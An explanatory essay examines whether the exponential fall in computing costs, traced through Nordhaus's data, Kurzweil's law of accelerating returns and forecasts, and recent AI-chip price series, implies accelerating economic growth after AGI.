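# Price-performance growth of information technologies and whether it implies accelerating economic growth after AGI

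## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Information technologies are the machines and methods people use to calculate, store data and send it. For about a century, the price of a given amount of their performance has fallen at a roughly constant percentage rate, while the economies that use them have grown far more slowly. Some writers expect that once artificial intelligence (AI) can do the work people now do, the whole economy will improve as fast as computing does, or faster.

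Computing has improved much faster than incomes have grown. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, by the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015), charts the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard computation on an axis spanning sixteen powers of ten. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), notes that the computer on an ordinary desk has 100 million times more transistors than people had at their disposal in the 1970s. A rise of that size since the early 1970s is about 40% a year. US income per person grew about 2% a year, roughly tripling over the same period.

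That 2% rate has held steady for more than a century. In slides for a May 2026 talk with the same title, Jones shows US income per person staying close to a line of 2.0% annual growth since 1880. A textbook chapter, *Comparing Economies Across Time and Space*, puts the average at 1.9% for 1900 to 2013, enough to multiply output per person more than eight times. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived during this period. Jones concludes that apparently none of them changed the long-run rate, in the journal version of Jones's essay quoted by Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). They may still have contributed, since Jones also raises the possibility that growth would have slowed without them.

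Growth also need not stay at 2%. In their survey of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2023) point out that constant growth looks like a recent anomaly in the longer run of history. World growth clearly sped up with the Industrial Revolution, and they see no reason to rule out another acceleration.

### The argument in four premises

The inference from cheap computing to fast growth has four steps.

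1. Information technologies improve exponentially in price-performance: the amount of computing or storage that a dollar buys, after inflation, grows at a constant percentage rate.
2. They will go on doing so.
3. After artificial general intelligence (AGI), work becomes an information technology. A job that a person does today becomes a computation, and it gets cheaper as computing gets cheaper.
4. Output follows. Once work improves at the pace of computing, the economy as a whole does too.

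The first premise has a modest version about computing and a sweeping version about all information technology. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Rieber, 2014) quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil stating the sweeping version: "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace."

The third depends on what AGI means. Trammell and Korinek define it as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, which is the definition used here. Jones considers something broader, AI for cognitive tasks plus advanced robots for physical ones, so that machines can do everything a person can. The difference matters because AI that can do every desk job cannot necessarily do physical work, and robots need parts other than chips.

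A person can accept one step and reject the next. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and a leading economist, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a man can do, but he still expected productivity to rise without great acceleration. Nordhaus, who recounts this, thinks Simon was probably wrong about productivity, because it should accelerate greatly if computers can duplicate humans.

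### Price-performance, output and productivity

Price-performance is how much of a technical service, such as operations per second, one unit of money buys after inflation. Moore's law is the narrower observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This doubling is only one cause of better price-performance. The distinction matters, according to a speaker in STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a transcript from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, because people buy computation and storage rather than transistors. Price-performance also allows comparisons with machines that have no transistors, from vacuum-tube and relay computers back to mechanical calculators. Charts of price-performance usually plot the best machines of their day, so they show the frontier rather than what a typical buyer got.

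Writers often confuse the two measures. Jones's figure of 100 million refers to transistor count in the working paper and computing power in the journal version, and Conversable Economist treats it as a fall in price. Trammell and Korinek use "Moore's Law" for a doubling of semiconductor efficiency every 18 months. The doubling time matters because doubling every 18 months for 20 years gives about ten times the gain of doubling every two years.

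Output here means real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services a country produces, adjusted for inflation. To remove inflation from computer prices, statisticians use a hedonic price index, which adjusts for quality, so that a better computer at the same price counts as a price fall. Better computers therefore raise real GDP, but each product's contribution to growth is proportional to its cost share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it. If computers account for 2% of spending and improve by 10% a year, they add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

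Productivity is output relative to what goes into producing it. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth not explained by more labour or more capital (machines, buildings, software and the like). An economy can raise its output by working longer hours or building more factories, but when TFP rises, it gets more output from the same hours and factories.

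Yearly rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. The textbook chapter gives the rule of 70, which estimates the doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate. At 2% a year, doubling takes 35 years. The rule is less accurate at high rates. At 40%, it gives 1.75 years, while the exact figure is just over 2 years. At 100%, doubling takes one year. A price that falls by about 29% a year is equivalent to price-performance that rises by 40% a year.

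### Substitutes and complements

Whether output grows with computing depends above all on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If one good becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, the ratio of the quantity bought of the first to that of the second rises by σ percent. The two goods are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Factory-made and handmade goods are substitutes. Trammell and Korinek note that as factory goods became plentiful after the Industrial Revolution, people spent larger shares of their incomes on them. Bicycle frames and wheels are perfect complements, with σ equal to zero. A workshop with 100 wheels can build only 50 bicycles, even if frames become free.

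Nordhaus turns this into a formula for two goods whose productivity grows at constant rates h₁ and h₂. The ratio of their shares in spending changes each year by

(σ − 1) × (h₁ − h₂).

Suppose computers start at 2.0% of spending and improve by 10% a year while everything else stands still. If σ is 1.25, their share grows by about 2.5% a year and reaches roughly 2.6% after a decade. If σ is 0.75, the same technical progress shrinks their share to about 1.6%. Over a long enough period, the fast-improving good takes up nearly all spending in the first case, and total growth rises towards its rate of improvement. In the second case its share dwindles, and total growth falls towards the rate of the slow good.

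The same logic applies between machines and workers in production, where the measure to watch is the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers. It also applies between tasks. When tasks are complements, the essential ones that improve slowly are weak links, which limit output however good the others become. In the model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), total output stays finite even with an infinite supply of some tasks.

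### Four different conclusions

"AI will transform growth" can mean at least four things, each requiring different evidence. In the table, output starts at 100 in every case and population stays constant. The numbers are illustrative, chosen to show the shape of each growth path.

| Conclusion | Rule | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2% a year | 110 | 122 | 135 | 149 |
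| One-time rise in level | 20% extra within five years, otherwise 2% a year | 132 | 146 | 162 | 178 |
| Higher constant growth rate | 5% a year | 128 | 163 | 208 | 265 |
| Rising growth rate | 2% in the first year, then one point more each year | 122 | 187 | 360 | 859 |
| Finite-time singularity | Growth starts at 2% and doubles whenever the time left until year 20 halves | 112 | 132 | 174 | infinite |

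A one-time rise in GDP leaves people permanently richer, but the growth rate then returns to what it was. The rise need not be small. According to Conversable Economist, GDP rises by 19% in one of Jones's illustrative calculations if AI replaces all cognitive labour.

Growth at a higher constant rate is still exponential, but its effects build up quickly. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely, Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that ten years of growth at 20% a year would bring about as much progress as 90 years at the old rate of 2%.

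Accelerating growth means that the percentage growth rate rises, say from 3% to 3.5% to 4%. Growth at a constant 2% a year is not accelerating in this sense, even though it adds more dollars of output each year than the year before. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call the extreme version a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date.

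Their Type II explosion is the finite-time singularity, in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. It comes from an equation of the form

dA/dt = A^(1+φ),

where A is the level of technology and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. This is a very simple idea production function, an equation that relates research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of new discoveries. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate equals A^φ. If φ is zero, growth is constant. If φ is even slightly above zero, each advance raises the growth rate, which brings the next advance sooner, and A passes every finite number before the date t* = 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting level. The last row of the table follows the same kind of equation, applied to output and scaled to begin at 2%.

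Basic physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth, as Trammell and Korinek (2020) observe in an earlier version of their survey. A model with a singularity must therefore break down before the predicted date. It can still describe a period of very fast growth that lasts until land, energy or some other limit begins to bind.

Writers use "singularity" to mean different things, so the word does little to clarify the claim. Aghion and colleagues read the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge as predicting a Type II explosion and Kurzweil as expecting a Type I, while Nordhaus uses the word for any sharp and continuing acceleration.

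In the table, the four scenarios rank in the opposite order at year 5 from year 20. At year 5 the one-time rise is first and the singularity is last, barely above the path with no change. Even in year 19, the singularity path is only at about 331, well behind the accelerating path. A few years of good or bad growth figures are therefore not enough to tell which path an economy is on.

The other is that the four premises, as stated, lead only to the second conclusion. If work improves at a constant 40% a year and output keeps pace, then output also grows at a constant 40% a year. Output would be about 840 times larger after 20 years, but the growth rate would stay constant after its initial jump from 2% to 40%. For the growth rate to keep rising, the argument also needs a feedback loop. Machines might build more machines, with each generation better at building than the last. In an example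 from Trammell and Korinek, robots double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. Alternatively, machines might do the research that improves machines.

### Where the doubts fall

Rieber objects that the first premise is too broad, since some trends in information technology are not exponential. On the second, Nordhaus thought that growth in chip speeds might already have slowed in the decade before 2015, and Trammell and Korinek add that sustaining Moore's law has required ever more researchers. Nordhaus is also wary of the third, because computing speed does not easily turn into human intelligence. Jones accepts that growth may well accelerate but doubts that output will follow computing closely or soon, because the tasks that are weak links will hold it back until machines can do nearly all of them.

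## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and his economic forecast

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known argument that cheap computing leads to fast economic growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technology improves exponentially, that its rate of improvement is itself rising, and that economic growth is accelerating with it. He gave numbers and dates for many of these claims, and enough time has passed to check them.

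### The law and the 49 machines

The law starts from a feedback loop in which engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so each generation of tools helps people produce the next one faster. Kurzweil sees the same pattern in biological evolution, where the appearance of DNA sped up the stages that followed. In a second loop, people spend more on improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective, which in Kurzweil's view makes the growth rate itself increase.

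Progress within any single method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then leveling off. Overall growth continues because another paradigm takes over. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) gives an example from the 1950s. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them smaller and still hold a vacuum, and by then transistors already had a market in portable radios. Kurzweil counts five paradigms since 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

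Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 famous twentieth-century calculators and computers, plotted by inflation-adjusted speed per $1,000. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Annual growth therefore rose from 26% to 100%.

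Kurzweil also made a broader claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's pace. This is much harder to test because overall progress has no unit comparable to calculations per second per dollar. Kurzweil gauges it by how quickly major innovations arrive and spread, and people can disagree about which innovations are major. His economic forecast nevertheless uses the same ten-year doubling time.

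### Where the second exponential comes from

Kurzweil gave the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. V is the power of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. He makes two assumptions, with c₁ and c₂ as constants:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

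The first means that twice the knowledge gives computers twice as good. The second means that computers twice as good add to knowledge twice as fast. Substituting one into the other gives

dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t),

where W₀ is the starting level of knowledge. Knowledge grows at the constant rate c₁c₂, and so does computing power. The feedback between computers and knowledge therefore produces exponential growth but no acceleration. Even this much requires that discoveries do not get harder to make as knowledge accumulates. Kurzweil considers his assumption conservative, because innovations multiply one another's effects.

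To get the upward curve in his chart, he adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that they grow exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises over time. The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. (The appendix omits the "− 1", which changes only the meaning of W₀.) In the 2001 essay's formula, the exponent grows with the square of time, which gives accelerating growth but not a double exponential. The appendix corrects this mistake.

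The growth rate in this model is c₁c₂N, so if resources (N) double every ten years, the growth rate does too. With constant resources, the growth rate is constant and the model reduces to the first formula. The second exponential therefore comes from Kurzweil's assumption that N grows exponentially.

Kurzweil also derives double-exponential growth in a second way. An equation such as dW/dt = W² leads to a finite-time singularity, which he finds hard to believe because matter and energy are finite. He therefore uses dW/dt = W + W ln W, where the W ln W term represents the benefits of networks. But he chose that term partly because the trends to date fit a double exponential, so the derivation is not independent evidence for one.

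Whether N can keep growing exponentially depends on the rest of the economy, since people pay for computing out of what they produce. Suppose spending on computing starts at 2% of GDP and grows by 10% a year while GDP grows by 3%. Computing would take 10% of GDP after about 25 years and all of it after about 60. Well before then, N would have to slow to the pace of the economy. At 3% a year, N doubles every 23 years, and so does the growth rate of knowledge. This is still double exponential growth, but it is slower and requires a growing economy as an input, so it cannot also explain why the economy grows.

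### One sentence about the economy

None of Kurzweil's equations includes economic output, and he covers the step from computing to GDP in a single sentence of the appendix: "The exponentially growing power of technology results in exponential growth of the economy." He adds that this pattern goes back at least a century and that the economy has always returned to its path after recessions, including the Great Depression.

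The observation about the past century is correct, but it barely supports the argument. The economy and computing can both grow exponentially for a very long time without the slower one catching up. By Kurzweil's own figures, the annual growth rate of computing roughly quadrupled during the twentieth century, while the growth rate of US income per person hardly changed.

An equation for output would need at least computing's share of spending and the elasticity of substitution between computing and everything else. It would also link spending on computing (N) to knowledge (W). If output rises as a fixed power of W, and a fixed share of output goes to computing, then N rises with W and the model produces the singularity that Kurzweil rejected. His model avoids this only because N grows independently of W.

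### The hardware forecasts

Kurzweil fitted a formula to his twentieth-century machines, with S as calculations per second for $1,000:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The table gives the values that follow from it.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
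| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

He forecast from this curve that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. He estimated that simulating the functions of a human brain takes this much computing capacity. The same capacity would cost one cent around 2037, and by about 2049 $1,000 would buy the capacity of ten billion brains.

The first of these dates has passed, and Kurzweil has supplied figures for checking his forecast. In an essay for *The Economist*, reposted by the blogger Deric Bownds (2024) in *How AI will transform physical world*, Kurzweil says that the best hardware available in November 2023 performed 48 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 4.8 × 10^13 for $1,000. That is about 1/200 of what he had forecast. He puts Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that was new in 2024, at more than 500 billion per dollar, which is still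 about 1/20 of the forecast. Allowing for inflation since 2005 would narrow both gaps a little.

Much of the shortfall arose because growth did not accelerate as Kurzweil had predicted. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. His formula implied a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. The actual gain works out to one doubling every 16 months, the figure he now uses, whereas in 2001 he put the doubling time at a year and falling. He describes his new chart, which covers 1939 to 2023, as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means a single exponential. The new chart leaves out the slow machines of the early twentieth century, which accounted for some of the earlier curvature.

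An 11,200-fold improvement in 18 years is still very large. Kurzweil's figures support the plain form of the first premise, that price-performance grows exponentially, but not his stronger claim that the growth rate keeps rising.

### The forecast of faster growth

Kurzweil declared in a heading in the economic part of his 2001 essay that the growth of the 1990s was "not a bubble". US labour productivity had grown by 1.6% a year until 1994 and by 2.4% a year after that. In one quarter of 2000 it grew at an annual rate of 5.3%. He took this acceleration as the start of the steep part of an exponential curve. He also argued that official statistics understate growth because they miss many improvements in quality.

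According to Kurzweil, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, treated 3.5% a year as the fastest growth the economy could sustain without inflation. He wrote that the economy "wants" to grow faster and could safely do so in less than a year. He thought that recessions would probably be shallow and short, and that stock prices should triple once investors understood all this, adding $40 trillion to the $20 trillion that shares were then worth. He also claimed that the underlying rate of economic growth would keep doubling about every decade.

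This is accelerating growth in the strict sense. Kurzweil accused economists of "linear" thinking, but he was objecting to their assumption that the percentage growth rate would stay the same. As he described them, the forecasts for Social Security, the US state pension, assumed a fixed 3.5% a year.

The claim also goes well beyond his own data on computers. In the formula he fitted to the 49 machines, the growth rate of computing takes about 57 years to double, but he expected the growth rate of the economy to double in ten. The economy would have to accelerate more than five times as fast as the technology supposed to drive it.

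In *Kurzweilomics*, the economist Arnold Kling (2005) worked out what the forecast would mean for incomes. He started with productivity growth of 3.5% a year for the decade ending in 2005 and assumed the rate would double each decade, to 7% and then 14%. Output per worker would rise more than sevenfold by 2025, and average income would go from $35,000 to over $250,000 in constant dollars. Kling wrote that Americans would then pay off their public debts "the way someone who wins a million-dollar lottery pays off a car loan". He thought the productivity data of the previous decade were reasonably consistent with an economy that could outgrow its obligations, but he was not comfortable letting the government rely on that happening.

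In January 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, returned to these forecasts in *Kurzweilomics Revisited*. It found that growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years between 2002 and 2024: 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Real Gross Domestic Product* series shows growth of 6.2% in 2021, 2.5% in 2022, 2.9% in 2023, 2.8% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, which makes two years out of 24. If growth had doubled every decade from 3.5% in 2001, it would have been above 18% in 2025.

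Incomes fell just as far short of Kling's calculation. FAI puts real GDP per person at about $44,000 in 2005 and about $70,000 now. That 1.6-fold rise is probably too high, since twenty years of growth at the usual 2% would give only a 1.5-fold rise. Recessions have not all been shallow either. FAI points out that the essay was followed about seven years later by the deepest recession since the Great Depression.

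Kurzweil's remark about 3.5% was about what the economy could do, and he blamed high interest rates for holding it back. This is a weak defence, because he wrote in the same essay that the Federal Reserve has little real power. It also doesn't defend his forecast of a growth rate that doubles every decade. According to FAI, he left the 3.5% paragraph out of later reprints, and the 2005 book repeated the World Bank's growth forecasts instead of offering his own.

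FAI also noted that quarterly growth under the Trump administration had mostly been above 3.5%. The latest figures are more mixed. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports annualised growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports growth of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third. None of these figures would be surprising without AGI. FAI fitted a standard textbook model to quarterly growth since late 2020 and found that a quarter at 10% would be far outside the predicted range, but a quarter at 5% would not.

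### Why growth did not follow

In a passage FAI quotes from his 2024 book, Kurzweil now acknowledges the puzzle that measured productivity growth has slowed since the internet revolution of the 1990s. He attributes this mainly to GDP leaving out most of the value of free or very cheap digital products. FAI notes that even if he is right, value that never passes through a taxable sale cannot pay off public debt, which is what Kling had hoped it would do.

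Others doubted the link as soon as Kling posted his essay on a blog at Econlib (2005). The economist Barkley Rosser replied that faster innovation need not mean faster productivity growth if research and development has diminishing returns. He wrote that the number of patents had been accelerating for decades with only minor changes in productivity growth. Another reader, Bernard Yomtov, said his computer was many times more powerful than the one he had owned five years earlier, but he did not think he got anything like that much more done on it.

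FAI similarly criticizes Kurzweil for assuming that people can forecast technical progress and that progress translates directly into productivity. It finds the second assumption less secure. Better computers can even reduce output. FAI cites a 2021 paper by Aguiar and colleagues, who suggest that better video games and other recreational computing led young men to work less.

### Food, housing and medicine

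In his more recent writing, Kurzweil explains more fully how cheap computing could reach the rest of the economy. Goods that are not information technologies today would start to improve like them. In the essay for *The Economist*, he wrote that the cost of almost everything, from food and clothing to cars, comes largely from energy, labour and raw materials. AI would lower all three by finding better materials for solar cells and batteries, running robots, and replacing rare elements with common ones. Kurzweil expects this to bring "enormous material abundance". Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports his forecasts that data-guided vertical farming will make the cost of food plummet by the late 2020s and that 3-D printing will end housing shortages.

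This is a better argument than the sentence in the appendix because it specifies which costs have to fall. But they may not fall as fast as the cost of computing, and the costs in Kurzweil's own examples have fallen at very different rates. He reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997% since 2005, halving roughly every 15 months, as fast as computing. Solar cells have become 99.7% cheaper per watt since 1975, halving about every six years. Food and houses have more in common with solar panels, which have to be manufactured, transported and installed, than with DNA sequencing, which produces data.

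Medicine falls somewhere between the two. Kurzweil expects computers to simulate cells, then organs, then the whole body, until simulations eventually replace clinical trials on patients. In Econlib's *Ray Kurzweil on how AI will transform energy, manufacturing and medicine*, an economist objects that this forecast will come true only if the US Food and Drug Administration gives up much of its control over which drugs people may take. Readers who had worked with biologists or practised medicine thought the larger obstacle was scientific. They wrote that too little is known about the body to tell whether a new drug will help or harm without giving it to people.

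## How fast computing has become cheaper

Kurzweil based his first curve on 49 machines. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers the prices and speeds of 253 devices, from pencil and paper in 1850 to the desktop computers of 2006. The larger sample supports the first premise, but the pace of improvement is much less regular than Kurzweil's curve suggests.

### Prices since 1850

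Nordhaus's unit of computing power is one person calculating by hand, who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He rated early adding machines by how fast they added. For computers from the 1940s to about 1975 he used a formula that combines word length, memory, calculation time and input-output time. For later machines he used benchmarks, which time a computer on a fixed set of tasks such as compressing files or playing chess.

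Errors could build up when several measures are spliced together over such a long period. As a check, a colleague timed an ordinary PC on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The PC was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil by those timings and 410 billion times as powerful by the spliced index, which is close agreement over such a wide range.

Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted price of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion, so computation per dollar grew by an average of 21% a year. Wages rose over the same period, so computing became about 73 trillion times cheaper relative to an hour of labour.

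Very little of the fall in the cost of computing happened before the Second World War, and the decline sped up around 1944. The best pre-war machines worked at 10 to 100 times the speed of a person, and Nordhaus estimates that computing productivity grew by around 3% a year in that era, probably close to the average for the whole economy. As late as 1946, an abacus champion in Tokyo beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four contests out of five.

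Nordhaus reports logarithmic growth rates, which are easy to misread. If a dollar buys twice as much computing as it did a year ago, performance per dollar has risen by 100%, the price of a given amount of computing has fallen by 50%, and the logarithmic growth rate is 69%. The table converts his estimates for each postwar period into ordinary percentage growth in computation per dollar.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
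|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 14 months |

In Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time shrinks smoothly throughout the century. But in Nordhaus's data, progress jumps in the 1940s, slows for three decades, and then jumps again. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

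### What a straight line conceals

On a logarithmic chart of computing prices, the post-war points appear to fall roughly along a straight line, but large departures from that line look small on an axis that covers sixteen powers of ten.

On a logarithmic chart, draw­ing a straight line between Nordhaus's estimated prices for 1945 and 2006 gives a 1985 price about 70 times lower than the actual one. The gap takes up only about a ninth of the chart's price axis, and the scatter of individual machines partly covers it. Buyers had to wait nearly six years, until about 1991, for prices to fall to the line's 1985 level.

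This matters for the second premise because people who extrapolate a century-long trend are relying on an average of fast and slow periods, and a slow period can last longer than most economic forecasts cover.

### The figure of 53% a year

In the 2017 draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus writes that the cost of a standard computation declined by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. This cannot be literally true, because a 53% annual decline over 74 years would reduce the cost by 24 powers of ten, and the whole axis of his chart spans only sixteen.

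The 53% figure makes sense as annual growth in computation per dollar, which is equivalent to a price fall of about 35% a year. Over 74 years, this growth comes to a little under 14 powers of ten, which fits on the chart. The figure does not work as a logarithmic rate, because that would give 17 powers of ten, and prices in the 1940s were already well below the top of the axis.

Nordhaus's 2021 article has the same wording. An excerpt in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) still gives a 53% decline, with "percent" misprinted as "person". The excerpt also provides a check on this figure, because Nordhaus writes there that a 100-million-fold gain in speed equals about four decades of progress at recent rates. That gain would take 43 years if computation per dollar grew by 53% a year, but only 24 years if the price fell by 53% a year.

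### Exponential, or faster?

*A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) compares information technology with energy technology over more than a century, using the same three functions for each: storage, transport and transformation. The energy measures include watt-hours stored per kilogram or per dollar, and engine power per litre. Measures of information technology improved by 19–37% a year, and those of energy technology by 3–13%. Both trends appeared exponential, with no clear sign of levelling off. A technology that improves exponentially therefore won't necessarily improve as fast as computing.

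Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, went back to Koh and Magee's data on information and tested whether the growth rate was really constant. They had six measures: storage per unit of volume, bandwidth, calculations per second, and a version of each per dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setting machines, and fitted a curve that has exponential growth as a special case:

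y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are constants estimated from the data. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time keeps shrinking until it reaches zero at a definite date, which is a finite-time singularity. Nagy and colleagues found a negative λ for all six measures and rejected constant exponential growth every time.

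This is only weak support for Kurzweil, because other curves fit the data just as well. Nagy and colleagues also tried two ordinary exponentials joined at a break, with slower growth before it and faster growth after. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the joined exponentials did better than the curve with a singularity in five cases out of six. Kurzweil's double exponential did worse than the curve with a singularity in four out of six. The differences were too small to show which curve was best, and Nagy and colleagues warn that a good fit to the past may not predict the future.

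Much therefore depends on how to treat the machines built before 1945, because a single jump in the 1940s would make a century of data look faster than exponential even if growth had been steady before and after it. In contrast to Nagy and colleagues, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that individual technologies improve at constant yearly rates in the long run and that apparent S-curves are short stretches of a noisy exponential. The two views are easier to reconcile over a few decades, where a constant rate is often a fair approximation. Little in the recent record suggests that growth is still speeding up. Kurzweil's newer chart is roughly straight, and Blok, who tracked the prices of computer components in *Trends in Computing* (2011) and updated the data until 2021, added a note that the trends had by then slowed dramatically.

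### How the measure changes the rate

According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, Intel's first logic chip had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. The book gives the growth rate as 34% a year, which is another logarithmic rate, equivalent to ordinary growth of 40% a year or a doubling about every two years. Measuring price-performance also requires a cost. A speaker at the workshop behind the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) assumed that manufacturers could fit four times as many devices on a given area of silicon every three years, while the cost of processing that area stayed the same. The cost per device then falls by 37% a year, so a dollar buys 59% more devices each year.

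Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001, computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law implies. Benchmarks come closer to what users experience, but their results differ. He compared two of them on the same 30 PCs over 11 months, and performance per dollar rose by 27% a year on one and 46% on the other. The tests' publishers could not explain the difference. No benchmark he examined weighted its tasks by economic importance, and one widely used PC test included a problem in quantum chromodynamics, a branch of particle physics.

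Statistical agencies use hedonic price indexes to adjust computer prices for quality. Statisticians usually compare many computer models to estimate how much each feature adds to the price. An equation that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics used for desktop computers until 2003 included clock speed, memory, hard-drive size and whether the machine came with speakers, but no direct test of performance.

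The table shows how much the methods' estimates differ for roughly the same years. All the figures come from Nordhaus's 2007 article, converted to ordinary growth in what a dollar buys.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Official hedonic index, computers and peripherals | 1990–2004 | 19% |
| Official hedonic index, personal computers | 1990–2004 | 33% |
| Academic hedonic index, personal computers | 1989–1999 | 47% |
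| PC benchmark (WorldBench) | 1992–2002 | 68% |
| Nordhaus's computing-power index | 1992–2002 | 86% |

At 19% a year, a dollar buys about six times as much after a decade. At 86% it buys about 500 times as much.

Nordhaus explains the gap mainly by noting that a computer does much more than compute. In late 2005 an $809 Dell desktop contained a processor that cost $218. The other $591 paid for the disk, case, ports, software and assembly, which probably fell in price more slowly than the processor. This is correct, but in his worked example adjusting for it changes the annual price decline only from 45% to 48%. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as the lack of performance measures in the official indexes.

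An engineer who wants to know when a dollar will buy a given number of operations needs the performance index. A price index for whole machines is better for estimating the effect on GDP, because people buy whole machines. It shows computing getting cheaper much more slowly than the performance index does.

### AI chips since 2023

Most spending on AI hardware goes to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Estimates of their progress also vary with the measure. A comparison by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists doubling times from 1.08 years for "Huang's law", which concerns GPU speed alone, to 4.4 years for one estimate of speed per dollar. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that the peak speed of AI chips in 16-bit calculations grew 36% a year. Newer chips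 can use shorter, less precise numbers, which makes them faster still if the model works well at that precision.

Epoch AI's newest price series divides the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money spent on them, in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The series measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so running twice as fast on numbers half as long does not count as an improvement.

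Progress over these three years was uneven. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year over the next 18 months as customers moved from Nvidia's H100 to its next generation, Blackwell. Someone who looked at only one of these periods would have concluded either that growth had almost stopped or that it had accelerated. Growth looks steadier over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, first sold in volume in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its 2016 launch and is roughly 200 times as powerful. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, which also comes to 49% a year.

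Chip prices reflect profit margins as well as technology. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e provided about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU and what customers pay Nvidia for the GB300, which includes Nvidia's high margin. Some of the gap would disappear if Google's chip carried the same markup. The H100's performance per dollar rose 25% between early 2023 and late 2025 with no change in the chip, because Epoch's estimate of its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while prices in general rose.

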